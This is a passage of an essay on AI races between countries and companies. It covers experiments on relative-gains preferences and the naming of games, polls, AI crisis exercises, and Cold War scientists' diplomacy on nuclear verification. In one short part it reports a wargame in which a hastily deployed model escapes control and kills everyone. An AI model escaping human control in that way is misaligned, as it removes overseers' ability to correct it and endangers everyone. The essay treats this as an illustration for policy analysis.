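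People care much less about their position in some other matters. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes results from two surveys by Solnick and Hemenway. In the first, from 1998, attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods, and vacation time was the least positional. In the second, published in 2005, health and safety were among the least positional. Respondents also cared less about their position in bad things, such as potholes, than in good things, such as eating at restaurants.

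These results suggest that most people would judge a catastrophe in absolute terms, because it is both bad and a matter of safety. But respondents also made more positional choices about public goods than about private ones, and a national lead in AI is closer to a public good. The same person might therefore be competitive about their country's lead in AI but not about AI's risks.

### Players who pay to widen the gap

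Between 1959 and 1962, Alvin Scodel, J. Sayer Minas and colleagues found in experiments with real payments that players often chose options that reduced their own earnings but reduced their opponent's more. They did this even in a game where cooperating earned a player more whatever the opponent did.

Suppose that a player who refuses to cooperate in such a game loses 1 point and makes the opponent lose 3. Players who care only about their own points will never refuse, but those with a k above one-third will. In 1967, David Messick and Warren Thorngate also found that many players tried to maximise the difference between the two scores rather than their own score. But when the points are worth only pennies, beating the other player may be the most interesting thing to do, so these games probably exaggerate how much people would give up for a lead when the stakes are high.

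Other experiments have found more generosity. In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, Charness and Rabin gave participants a range of simple games in which they could give up money to change what others received. Participants cared more about raising everyone's payoffs, especially those of the people who had least, than about reducing differences between payoffs. Someone who pays to make another player richer has, in effect, a negative k. But participants became less willing to make sacrifices when others refused to, and sometimes punished unfair behaviour. Their generosity therefore depended on what they thought of the other players, as restraint does in a trust dilemma.

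### Helping one's own group and harming another

AI races are between companies and countries, and people may behave differently on behalf of a group. In the best-known experiments on this, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues divided schoolboys in Bristol into groups on trivial grounds (*Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, 1971). They told the 64 boys in the first series, aged 14 and 15, that the groups reflected how they had done in a test of visual judgement (Age of the Sage, *Henri Tajfel, experiments*). The second series had 48 boys, supposedly grouped by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky (Neeson, *Two Key Studies of Prejudice & Discrimination*).

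Each boy divided money between two others, knowing only which group each belonged to. His choices did not affect his own pay. One list of options ran from 7 points for a boy in his own group and 1 for a boy in the other group, to 19 and 25. The last option gave the most to his own group and the most in total, while the first gave his own group the largest lead. A boy who valued each option at his own group's points minus k times the other group's would choose 7 and 1 if his k was above 0.5.

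The size of the joint total had no significant effect on how the boys divided the money. Their own group's profit had some effect, but the clearest effect was that they tried to maximise the difference between the groups, even at their own group's expense. These are average effects, so some boys may not have chosen 7 and 1 over 19 and 25.

In earlier studies, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif had groups of boys at a holiday camp compete in contests that only one group could win. Tajfel and Turner (1979) cite the Bristol experiments as evidence that groups can discriminate against each other even without such a contest. If so, making an AI race less zero-sum might not remove the wish to win it.

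The number of groups may matter, however. *The minimal group paradigm* reports an experiment in which people did not discriminate when there were three groups instead of two, perhaps because two groups make it easier to think in terms of "us" and "them". The finding is preliminary, and people outside the laboratory often discriminate against several groups at once. The finding is consistent with Snidal's result that relative gains matter less with more competitors, but the suggested reason is psychological instead of strategic.

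In the Bristol experiments, boys could not reward their own group without also deciding what the other group got. Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv separated the two in an experiment published in 2008. They gave money to each member of two small groups. A member could keep the money or pay it into one of two pools:

- the first pool benefited the member's own group and did nothing to the other group;
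- the second pool benefited the member's own group by the same amount and also took money from the other group.

Harming the other group cost nothing extra, so anyone with a k above zero should have preferred the second pool. Yet participants contributed almost only to the first. When group members could talk among themselves before playing, they gave more to their own group but became no more aggressive towards the other. In a later experiment, groups of three played the game repeatedly, and half of the groups had just been through a period of heightened conflict. Conflict between the groups fell significantly when people had a way to help their own group without harming the other.

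These were artificial groups with no history of hostility. In *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm used the same game with football fans and supporters of political parties. Participants were generally reluctant to harm the other side, except when a moral disagreement divided the groups. In another version of the game, they could benefit their own group with or without helping the other group. Greater hostility made them more likely to withhold help but not to actively harm the other group.

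This may explain why the Bristol boys seem so much more competitive than Halevy's participants. A boy who chose 7 and 1 was denying the other group a reward, which people do more readily than they take away something it already has. Many people who would refuse to sell a rival country advanced chips might therefore reject a policy that endangered the rival's population. The exception for moral disagreements is worrying, because American politicians often describe the contest with China as one between freedom and tyranny.

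### Who sees the world as zero-sum

In a 2015 study of 6,138 people in 37 countries, psychologists led by Joanna Różycka-Tran measured zero-sum belief with a scale of eight statements, such as "Life is so devised that when somebody gains, others have to lose." People who scored higher tended to trust others less, have lower self-esteem and think they were poorer than others. Zero-sum belief was also stronger in countries with lower incomes.

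Rudnev (2015), in *Belief in a Zero-Sum Game by Różycka-Tran, Boski & Wojciszke paper*, points out that distrust could as easily cause zero-sum belief as result from it. He is also surprised by some statements in the scale used to measure the belief, such as that a person who does much for others loses by it. Someone could agree with that without thinking that all gains come at another's expense.

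The researchers later combined samples from 43 countries, with 11,368 participants, in Różycka-Tran, Alessandri and colleagues (2018), *A test of construct isomorphism of the Belief in a Zero-Sum Game*. The table gives a few of the average scores, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement with the statements) to 7 (strong agreement).

| Country | Average score |
|---|---|
| Czech Republic (lowest) | 2.89 |
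| Israel | 2.93 |
| Russia | 3.15 |
| United States | 3.30 |
| All participants | 3.66 |
| China | 4.07 |
| Taiwan (highest) | 4.34 |

The gap between Chinese and American participants is fairly large, at about three-quarters of a standard deviation. But the Chinese average is close to the middle of the scale, so the typical Chinese participant neither accepted nor rejected the statements. All the participants were college students, and the scale asks about life in general. The averages are also a poor guide to how governments behave. Russian students had the third-lowest score of the 43 countries, though Russia had annexed Crimea a few years earlier.

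Someone may think that AI is zero-sum without thinking that life in general is, or the reverse. In *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs*, Davidai and Tepper (2023) distinguish a general zero-sum outlook from zero-sum beliefs about particular subjects, such as immigration or trade. They conclude from a review of the research that feeling threatened, thinking that resources are scarce, and having little chance to think carefully all encourage zero-sum beliefs. For example, people are more likely to see a negotiation as zero-sum if they expect a competitive opponent than if they expect a cooperative one.

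The economists Sahil Chinoy, Nathan Nunn, Sandra Sequeira and Stefanie Stantcheva surveyed 20,400 US residents about four generations of family history. They found that zero-sum thinking was related to whether people and their ancestors had moved up in the world, immigrated, or been enslaved. People who thought in zero-sum terms were more likely to support both redistribution and tighter limits on immigration, so the outlook isn't limited to one party. *The politics of zero-sum thinking* (Davidai and Ongis, 2019) similarly found, in six studies with 3,223 participants, that conservatives tended to see life as zero-sum when someone challenged the status quo, and liberals when someone upheld it.

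If family history shapes people's general outlook, officials are unlikely to change it quickly by calling AI positive-sum. Beliefs about AI in particular may be easier to change, especially if a sense of threat drives them.

### Believing that only the other side gains at one's expense

Roberts and Davidai's *The psychology of asymmetric zero-sum beliefs* (2022) found that people are more likely to believe that others gain at their expense than that they gain at the expense of others. These beliefs are inconsistent, because in a zero-sum contest between America and China, each country's gains would be the other's losses. The paper found this pattern in international relations as well as in negotiations, party politics and workplaces.

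Two countries whose citizens think like this would each see their own AI programme as harmless and the other's as a threat. British officials made much the same mistake about the British and German navies.

Opinion polls about zero-sum beliefs are hard to interpret. *Asymmetries in Responses to Attitude Statements* shows that agreement with a zero-sum claim changes when researchers rearrange it, for example by switching who gains and who loses. A pollster who asks whether China's progress in AI hurts America may therefore find more zero-sum belief than one who asks whether America's progress hurts China.

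People also tend to overestimate how zero-sum other people's beliefs are, largely because they imagine others as purely self-interested. Psychologists found this in 12 studies with 2,615 participants, published in 2025. This misjudgment can be enough to start a race in the trust dilemma with a two-thirds threshold. If the true chance that each side will hold back is 75% but its rival puts it at 60%, both will race, even though neither wants to be ahead or thinks the game is zero-sum.

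### Trade policies that make the other country lose

Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim studied national rivalry in a survey experiment published in 2017. They described a trade policy to a sample of Americans and varied who gained and who lost in the United States and in the trading partner. The respondents generally preferred policies that were good for Americans over policies that produced the largest total gains. This preference is compatible with a k of zero, because people can care more about their own country without wanting the other country to do badly.

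Respondents who saw a great deal of competition between countries preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its partner over one that helped both. This looks like a wish to be ahead, but they may also have feared, as realists do, what the partner would do with its gains. The experiment doesn't fully separate these two motives.

Mutz and Kim's respondents seem more hostile than Halevy's participants, most of whom chose not to hurt the other group even though doing so would have cost them nothing. One difference is that Halevy's participants had no reason to think the other group's money would be used against them, whereas people often expect a foreign rival's wealth to become military power.

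### What polls about AI ask

Polls on AI usually find large majorities for caution, but the results depend on what people have to give up for it. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, surveyed more than 3,000 US adults. They asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if this meant fewer rules. Of those surveyed, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed.

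An Axios Harris poll that May had a similar result, with 77% wanting companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, and 23% wanting them to move quickly in order to lead, even if they made mistakes. Neither question mentioned China. A respondent could want American companies to be careful while assuming they would stay ahead anyway.

A summer 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulating AI, came closer to asking about a race. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to make the United States the first country to get extremely powerful AI. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so someone who cared mainly about beating China could have chosen it for that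 reason.

A better poll question would state both the risk and the result of the race. Respondents might choose between a world where the United States and China are level, with a 2% chance of catastrophe, and one where the United States leads, with a 5% chance. Pollsters could then ask those who chose the lead whether they would still choose it if China were certain never to use its AI against the United States. Those who would still choose it have a positional preference, and the others want protection.

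### From the public to leaders

Findings about students and survey respondents have not been shown to apply to the people who run governments and AI companies. *A Warrior Society* (Różycka-Tran, Jurek and colleagues, 2019) compared 5,520 people in 30 countries and found that zero-sum belief was stronger where military spending was higher. This is only a correlation. Leaders might be responding to what their citizens believe, but having dangerous neighbours could also produce both the spending and the belief.

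In 2014 Brad LeVeck and colleagues published an experiment in which 102 American policymakers and business leaders, with an average of 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy, played the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. A player who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero. The leaders rejected low offers more often than students and members of the public did, and leaders with more experience demanded more.

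Suppose the sum is $100 and a player turns down an offer of $20. By the relative-gains formula, taking the offer scores 20 − 80k and refusing it scores 0, so the player acts as if k is above 0.25. But the player may only be punishing an unfair offer, and might accept an equal split. If so, the result suggests that leaders might reject a lopsided AI agreement even when signing would make their country safer, but it is weak evidence about whether they would reject an equal one.

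In 2022, Joshua Kertzer combined 162 comparisons of how political elites and ordinary citizens responded to the same experiments. He concluded that political scientists tend to exaggerate how much the two groups differ. This makes it more reasonable to use evidence from the public as a first guess about officials. But similar reactions in an experiment don't guarantee similar decisions in office, where officials have advisers, secret information and colleagues who can overrule them.

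Public opinion can also influence leaders who don't share it. In experiments published in 2020, Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo found that members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use military force when told that the public supported it. American AI policy in 2025 did not follow this pattern. Gallup's respondents chose safety rules over speed by almost nine to one that spring, but in July the White House published a plan for winning the AI race.

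## Whether describing a contest differently changes how people act

To test whether a contest's stated goal affects how people act, psychologists and economists have kept the payoffs fixed and changed only what players hear. Some told players what to care about, while others only renamed the game. Renaming is closer to what a government does if it stops talking about winning a race and starts talking about avoiding a catastrophe.

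### Telling players what to want

Deutsch (1958), in *Trust and suspicion*, had pairs of people play a prisoner's dilemma after hearing one of three instructions:

- care about the other player's result as much as your own;
- care only about your own result;
- do as well as you can, and also do better than the other player.

Ordóñez-Pinilla and Barbosa report in *Trust* that 89% of players cooperated after the joint instruction, 12.5% after the competitive one, and about a third after being told to care only about themselves.

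Deutsch in effect gave his players a relative-gains weight, k. A player's score is again their own payoff minus k times the other's. Suppose both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 4 and the other gets 0.

| Outcome for one player | Joint result (k = −1) | Own result (k = 0) | Relative result (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 3 | 0 |
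| Defects alone | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperates alone | 4 | 0 | −4 |

A player who cares about the joint result should cooperate whatever the other does, so the 89% is not surprising. The difference between the other two groups is more interesting, because defecting is the better choice for both. Players who care about their own results still have something to gain from mutual cooperation, and some of them try for it. For a purely relative player, it is worth no more than mutual defection. (Deutsch's competitive players were also supposed to want money, so their k was somewhere between 0 and 1.)

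Deutsch also found that letting players communicate made little difference after the joint or competitive instruction. Communication helped mainly when they cared only about their own results.

Ordóñez-Pinilla and Barbosa point out that Deutsch never checked whether players had adopted the goals he gave them. The players may just have done what they thought he wanted.

Pulford, Krockow and colleagues (2016) tested a gentler version in *Social Value Induction and Cooperation in the Centipede Game*. Two players alternate for up to eight turns, each choosing whether to stop the game and take the larger share of a pot or let it continue. Continuing doubles the pot but lets the other player stop and take the larger share. Some players read a reminder that their decisions would determine "who wins", and others read that their decisions would determine how many points both players earned.

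In the first experiment, with 60 students, games ended on average at turn 5.35 after the reminder about winning and at turn 5.85 after the reminder about joint earnings. Ending half a turn later raises the total money by roughly 40%. Players who read no reminder stopped earliest, at turn 4.90 on average, perhaps because they assumed they were supposed to beat each other.

A second experiment, with 114 people, gave weaker results. The gap between the same two reminders shrank to about a third of a turn, which could have been chance, and players without a reminder no longer stopped earliest. The only clear difference was between players reminded about winning, who stopped at turn 5.98 on average, and players reminded about their own money, who stopped at 6.72. If that result holds up, people can cooperate for longer without caring about each other, as long as they aren't trying to win.

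The evidence is weaker than one might expect from the number of players. Everyone in a session of the first experiment read the same reminder and played against the others in that session, so a few players who stopped early could influence the rest. Only two sessions used each reminder.

### Changing only the name

In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross had American students play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma without giving them a goal. The researchers called it the "Community Game" for some players and the "Wall Street Game" for others. Roughly two-thirds cooperated in the Community Game and one-third in the Wall Street Game. A second experiment with Israeli pilots also found a large effect. In both experiments, people who knew the players tried to predict who would cooperate, but they did no better than chance and greatly underestimated the effect of the name.

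Later results have been weaker. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) lists 11 experiments on the names of games. The table shows the ones that compared a "Community" name with a financial one and reported the size of the difference.

| Year | Name compared with "Community" | Players | Extra cooperation under "Community" (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Wall Street | 48 | 34.6 |
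| 2009 | Stock Exchange (groups of four) | 93 | −0.5 |
| 2012 | Stock Market | 448 | 18.5 |
| 2015 | Banker | 52 | −8.9 |
| 2020 | Stock Exchange | 204 | 10.7 |

Across the four experiments with pairs of players, the average effect, weighted by the number of players, is about 16 points, less than half the effect found in 2004. This is a crude average of different designs, but it suggests that names can matter and that the most famous result overstates their effect.

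Four other experiments on the list compared a special name with a neutral one, and none found a statistically significant difference. Dropping the word "race" may therefore achieve less than getting both sides to adopt a name that suggests a common purpose. A friendly name can also do worse than a competitive one. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports that players contributed more when the researchers called the game "Wall Street" than when they called it "Community".

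The 2023 paper also describes a new experiment with 188 people in Zurich, who played in groups of four. Each player had 20 points and could put any number of them into a shared account. The researchers multiplied the total by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each point put in returned only 0.4 points to the player who gave it but 1.6 to the group as a whole. When people played once, they contributed about the same amount whichever name the game had, averaging 11.2 points under "Community" and 11.5 under "Wall Street".

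A gap appeared when participants played ten rounds with changing partners. Contributions averaged 11.2 points under "Community" and 7.4 under "Wall Street", where contributions fell from 10.5 in the first round to 4.6 in the last. Most of the gap came from people who had been generous in an earlier test. In the last round, these people still contributed 67% of their points under "Community", but only 29% under "Wall Street". There were again only two sessions for each name, so one unusually generous session could account for much of the gap.

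### Changing wants or changing expectations

A name could make people want to cooperate or make them expect others to. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social framing effects*, separated the two by having one player move first and the other respond after seeing the move. The second player doesn't have to guess what the first will do, so the name "Community" should affect the second player's choice only if it made people want to cooperate.

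The effect of the name disappeared in this version, and also when only one of the two players controlled their own move. Both results suggest that the name had changed expectations.

A game whose money payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma can be a trust dilemma for players who dislike letting others down. With the payoffs used for Deutsch's experiment, suppose a player feels so bad about cheating a cooperative partner that the 4 points earned by cheating are worth only 2. If p is the chance that the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 1 + p, so the player should cooperate if p is above 50%. A name for the game that raises p from 45% to 55% changes the decision without changing what the player wants. Once the player has seen the partner's move, p is either 0 or 100%, and the name can no longer change it.

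Other experiments mostly support the idea that names affect behavior by changing what players expect of each other. *Do People Care about Social Context?* (Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2011) found that names had no effect in a game where one person divides money and the other has no choice, so expectations hardly matter. *Trust among the Avatars* (Atlas and Putterman, 2010) added suggestive text and photographs to a game in a virtual world, which changed how much players trusted others with their money but not how much the others gave back. In the leadership experiment, the advantage of "Wall Street" disappeared once the researchers took account of what players expected.

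The Zurich results fit less well, because players began the ten rounds with almost the same expectations under both names, and their expectations diverged only as they played. The name may have helped generous people keep acting generously, which others then noticed.

If the name given to a contest affects behavior mainly by changing what each side expects the other to do, describing an AI race differently could help two governments in a trust dilemma but would do little for two in a prisoner's dilemma.

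### Goals that two groups can reach only together

Muzafer Sherif's best-known camp study, at Robbers Cave in Oklahoma in 1954, is often cited as proof that a common goal can end a rivalry. He and his colleagues divided 22 boys of about 11 into two groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, kept them apart for the first week, and then held a tournament with prizes only for the winning group. The boys insulted each other, burned flags and raided each other's cabins.

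Bringing the groups together for meals and films did not help. The staff then arranged problems that neither group could easily solve alone. The water supply failed, the boys had to pool their money to hire a film, and they had to pull a truck that apparently wouldn't start. Hostility fell over several days. The share of Rattlers' friends who were Eagles rose from about 6% to 36%, and the share of Eagles' friends who were Rattlers rose from about 8% to 23%.

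Sherif changed more than the description of the contest. The tournament had ended, and the boys really needed water. The study therefore supports giving rivals a shared problem to work on, which is harder than telling them that they have one. It is also much easier to agree that a tap is dry than to agree on the chance of losing control of a future AI system. And a country that thinks it can make AI safe by itself won't think it needs its rivals' help to avoid catastrophe.

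The study also has serious weaknesses. It had no comparison group, so the boys might have become friendlier anyway once the tournament was over. They did not know they were in an experiment. The psychologist Michael Billig objected in 1976 that the staff were a third group with power over the other two.

In *The Lost Boys* (2018), the historian Gina Perry described an earlier camp that Sherif abandoned in 1953. The boys there had made friends before he divided them, and they refused to become enemies even when the staff tried to provoke them. This undermines Sherif's account of how easily competition creates hostility, and it gives a little hope that contacts between rivals will survive a race.

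### Exercises about an AI race

In AI crisis exercises, players act as governments or companies, which makes the exercises more realistic than a game about Wall Street. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session of one exercise, Intelligence Rising. The 12 players were former officials, academics and AI researchers. The teams believed that whoever built artificial general intelligence first would gain enormous power and wealth.

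The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which the moderator said made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. In a later turn, nobody spent anything on safety research. The moderator warned that a catastrophe was now only a matter of time and that the teams' best chance was to work together. The teams kept racing, and one eventually deployed a model without being sure it was safe. The model escaped control and killed everyone.

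The warning from the moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, was an attempt to change the goal mid-game, and it failed. But no other group played without the warning or started with different instructions, so the session illustrates how a race might go but doesn't test whether a different goal would have changed it. The designers also think advanced AI is near and very dangerous, and they wrote the rules to reflect that view. Gruetzemacher said he hoped players would leave with a sense of how quickly things could go wrong.

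Participants in RAND's Day After AGI exercises had a more open task. Working under a simulated national security adviser, they had to recommend to the president what to do, and they could decide what would count as success. Predd and colleagues report that participants' views on the advantage of being first affected how seriously they considered measures that might destabilise relations with China. Those who thought the advantage was large wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to cut short its usual procedures.

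These participants used their own criteria for success, so the exercises can't show how changing the criterion affects what people do. RAND could test this by giving every group the same intelligence reports but telling half of them to keep the United States ahead and the other half to prevent a catastrophe. A cheaper test would be to run Fernández Domingos and Han's online AI race again under two different names.

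Jake Sullivan told TIME that from 2022 officials from several departments met in the White House Situation Room to play out American and Chinese moves in an AI race. The details of these exercises are classified.

### High stakes, long contests and doubtful labels

Governments and AI companies have far more at stake than students playing for a few dollars. Television game shows offer some evidence about larger sums. In 117 games on one American show, the amount of money had no significant effect on whether players cooperated. *A Public Dilemma*, which analyses a show with large stakes, reports that players cooperated 40% of the time. This suggests that people can still cooperate when the stakes are high. However, the researchers couldn't change the names of the shows, so the effect of a name might disappear at high stakes.

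On the game show studied in *A Public Dilemma*, players' promises were good predictors of their own choices, but players were no more likely to cooperate when their opponents had promised to. A government could likewise be sincere about a new goal without its rival acting any differently.

In Ellingsen's experiment, the name of the game stopped mattering once a player had seen what the other did. Rival governments have long histories with each other and see much of what the other does. Chinese officials, for example, know about American chip controls whatever Washington calls its policy. Wording probably matters more for secret work, such as training unreleased models, where each side has to guess what the other is doing.

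A bigger difference is that in the laboratory, a researcher with no stake in the result tells both players the same name for the game. In an AI race, the description usually comes from a competitor. When Amodei called for pacing AI development, Chinese state newspapers treated the call as a competitive move.

In the trust dilemma with a two-thirds threshold, suppose a government puts the chance that its rival will hold back at 60%, and the rival then announces that its goal is to avoid catastrophe. If a rival that planned to race would be just as likely to say this as one that planned to hold back, the estimate should stay at 60%. If a rival that planned to hold back would always say it, but one that planned to race would say it only half the time, the estimate should rise to 75%. The announcement changes the government's decision only if a racing rival would make it less than 75% of the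 time. Since announcements are easy to make, a suspicious government will probably assume that a racing rival would make one more often than that, unless the announcement comes with something such a rival would be reluctant to do, such as letting inspectors in.

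## Scientists who carried the idea of shared risk between rivals

Governments tend to distrust a rival that says it wants to avoid catastrophe. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists partly overcame this distrust by meeting unofficially. A Soviet leader could dismiss an American official's warning about nuclear weapons as a ploy, but would find it harder to dismiss the same warning from Soviet physicists who had checked the reasoning.

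For such meetings to change policy, the scientists had to agree on how the danger worked, and leaders had to listen to them. Scientists could also help by finding a way to check whether a rival was holding back. In the trust dilemma with a two-thirds threshold, a government that holds back while its rival races gets a payoff of 0. Suppose it has a 90% chance of noticing in time to race on equal terms and get 2 instead. It should then hold back if it sees more than about a 17% chance that its rival will, rather than more than a two-thirds chance, so good monitoring can greatly reduce how much trust it needs.

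### Pugwash and the 1963 test ban

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto that he had signed with Albert Einstein and nine others. They argued that neither side could any longer achieve military victory, so people should ask how to prevent a war that would be "disastrous to all parties". They also called on scientists to meet, and 22 scientists from ten countries, including three from the Soviet Union, did so in July 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project when the German threat disappeared, later ran the Pugwash conferences for many years. Von Hippel writes in *Arms Control Physics* that the discussions sometimes served as an informal "backchannel" between the US and Soviet governments.

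One early subject was a ban on nuclear tests. In 1958 official experts from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that about 170 land stations could detect explosions down to roughly five kilotons. Within months, new measurements by American scientists showed that small underground blasts were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had assumed. The American government wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and the Soviet government suspected that the inspectors would be spies.

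At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed using sealed automatic stations to reduce the number of inspectors needed. The stations, soon known as "black boxes", would record tremors inside each country without foreign staff.

A made-up example shows why this might help. Suppose 100 tremors a year could be either earthquakes or secret tests, and one is a test. Inspectors visit a few sites chosen at random and always recognise a test site. The table gives their chance of catching the cheat within five years, with and without black boxes that rule out 90 of the tremors.

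| | 3 inspections a year | 7 inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| Without black boxes | 14% | 30% |
| With black boxes | 83% | 99.8% |

Three inspections with the boxes are far more effective than seven without them, provided nobody tampers with the boxes.

Khrushchev took up the idea within about three months of the scientists' meeting that proposed it. In a letter to Kennedy that December, he offered three automatic stations on Soviet territory and two or three inspections a year. An American government panel had already recommended unmanned stations in 1959, but the Soviet government could accept the idea more easily once Soviet scientists had helped to propose it.

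It did not produce a full ban. Khrushchev thought an American negotiator had said a few inspections would be enough, but Kennedy's officials wanted eight to ten and later seven. The treaty of August 1963 avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests legal. Each side could detect atmospheric tests from outside the other's borders, so the treaty needed neither black boxes nor inspectors.

There were also strong reasons for the treaty that had nothing to do with Pugwash. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders, radioactive fallout had alarmed the public, and both governments hoped to make it harder for other countries to develop nuclear weapons. The scientists' clearest influence was on the Soviet offer of December 1962, which the final treaty left out.

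### The argument against missile defences

Scientists had more to do with the idea behind the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, because the idea was far from obvious. A missile defence looks harmless, since it kills nobody and saves lives.

Suppose a country wants to be able to land 100 warheads in retaliation, which it thinks is enough to deter an attack. Its rival builds 100 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead, so the country adds another 100 warheads. The rival is no better protected, both sides have spent a lot of money, and if the interceptors fail, 200 warheads will land instead of 100. Limiting defences can therefore make it easier to limit missiles.

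According to von Hippel, American scientists told Soviet colleagues in 1964 that missile defences would not work against a determined adversary. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, made the same argument to Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin at a summit in June 1967, and Kosygin angrily rejected it. But five years later, his government signed a treaty that allowed each side only two defensive sites, with 100 interceptors at each. The two governments agreed in the preamble that limiting defences "would be a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms".

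The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued in 1992 that American experts taught the theory of arms control to their Soviet counterparts. In his account, a community of American strategists and scientists worked out the theory and persuaded their own government. It then spread to the Soviet Union, and the two governments wrote it into the treaty. Adler thinks theory had unusual influence because no two nuclear-armed sides had ever fought a nuclear war, so leaders had no experience to learn from.

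Soviet leaders could also have learned the argument without Pugwash. McNamara made it to them directly, and the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, who did not attend the conferences, accepted it too. In July 1967 Sakharov wrote to the party leadership in favour of the American proposal to limit missile defences and asked permission to publish an article about it, which the leadership refused. His letter shows that the idea had reached Moscow, and that even a famous scientist could explain it to the country's leaders without effect.

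Both governments had other reasons to sign the treaty. Missile defence systems were expensive and did not work well, and in August 1969 the US Senate split 50–50 over whether to build one. Soviet leaders feared that American defensive technology would overtake theirs, so the treaty protected their relative position as well as reducing a shared danger. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) attributes the treaty's success to its support from people with different aims. Some wanted fewer weapons, some wanted a more stable balance, and others wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union.

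The scientists may have contributed by making a limit on defences seem sensible, so that both governments could consider it when their interests also favoured it. This is a smaller role than Adler claims for them, but it fits the delay between the 1964 conversations and the treaty.

Soviet scientists later reminded American scientists of this argument, which had first come from the American side. In March 1983 President Reagan announced a missile defence plan that critics called Star Wars. A committee of Soviet scientists wrote an open letter asking American scientists whether they had changed their minds about such defences. The Soviet government opposed Reagan's plan, so it had good reason to let them. Von Hippel recalls in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms* that he and a colleague at the Federation of American Scientists replied that they wanted the ABM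 Treaty "strengthened rather than weakened".

### American instruments at a Soviet test site

The exchange of letters led to visits, which led to an experiment in verification. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, chaired the Soviet committee. He belonged to a group of three physicists and a historian whom, according to *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013), the Soviet leader listened to. They knew that any Soviet proposal would also have to be acceptable to Washington, so they looked for American partners outside government.

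Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly on the grounds that nobody could verify a ban. On 28 May 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around each country's main test site. NRDC wrote in its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) that the aim was to show that "verification is not an obstacle" to a moratorium or ban.

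American scientists began installing equipment near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, that July. Their leader, Thomas Cochran, said the instruments would detect any secret test. But the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the Soviet government had not decided whether the Americans could keep monitoring if it resumed testing. Cochran suspected it did not want foreigners to measure its explosions precisely. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during each test. In September 1987 the two teams set off three large chemical explosions to find out how sensitive the stations were.

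The project could verify little about actual Soviet tests, but it showed that a secretive government would let foreign scientists work next to one of its most sensitive sites. A government trying to win the arms race would have been reluctant to allow that, so the access was better evidence of Gorbachev's intentions than another speech. It was weaker evidence of his generals' intentions, because they could still keep their tests from being measured.

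In 1990 the two governments signed a protocol with a similar arrangement, which let each measure the other's larger tests from three seismic stations on the other's territory. The private project had shown that such stations were practical, but the governments had also made their own joint measurements in 1988, and the idea of stations inside each country went back to the Geneva experts of 1958. The project did not persuade the United States to stop testing, and US tests continued until 1992.

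### How much the scientists changed

Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, makes the fullest case that these contacts mattered on the Soviet side. His publisher's summary acknowledges the opposite view, that the scientists' influence was negligible and Reagan deserves sole credit for ending the Cold War. In a review of the book, Abrams (2001) described the belief that Reagan's hard line was vital as part of a "conservative mythology". Abrams was hardly neutral, since he helped found International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, one of the organisations Evangelista credits.

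Party officials decided which Soviet scientists could attend Pugwash, and delegates could not openly depart far from government policy. Sceptics therefore have good reason to suspect that some apparently independent agreements were Soviet negotiating positions. But this supervision was also useful, because the officials who controlled the delegates wanted to know what the Americans had said. A delegate with no official connections would have been freer to speak but less able to influence anyone at home.

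Documents that settle the matter are also hard to find. According to the interviewer's notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, Evangelista had worked in the Soviet archives and found less than one might hope. Much of the detailed evidence for the 1980s comes from von Hippel and other participants, who knew what was said but may overestimate its effect. According to the same notes, two senior Soviet figures, Georgy Arbatov and Eduard Shevardnadze, credited the Swedish politician Olof Palme, so ideas about common security also reached Moscow through politicians.

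Access to leaders was not enough, either. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025), one of Velikhov's admirers describes him as extremely influential with every Soviet and Russian leader from Brezhnev to Putin. But foreigners began monitoring the test site only under Gorbachev. Von Hippel and Kurokawa explain in *Citizen Scientist* (2021) that ending the arms race was part of a larger effort to reform the Soviet Union and bring it into the world economy. Gorbachev was therefore looking for ways to reassure Washington, and Velikhov's group could offer one.

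### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

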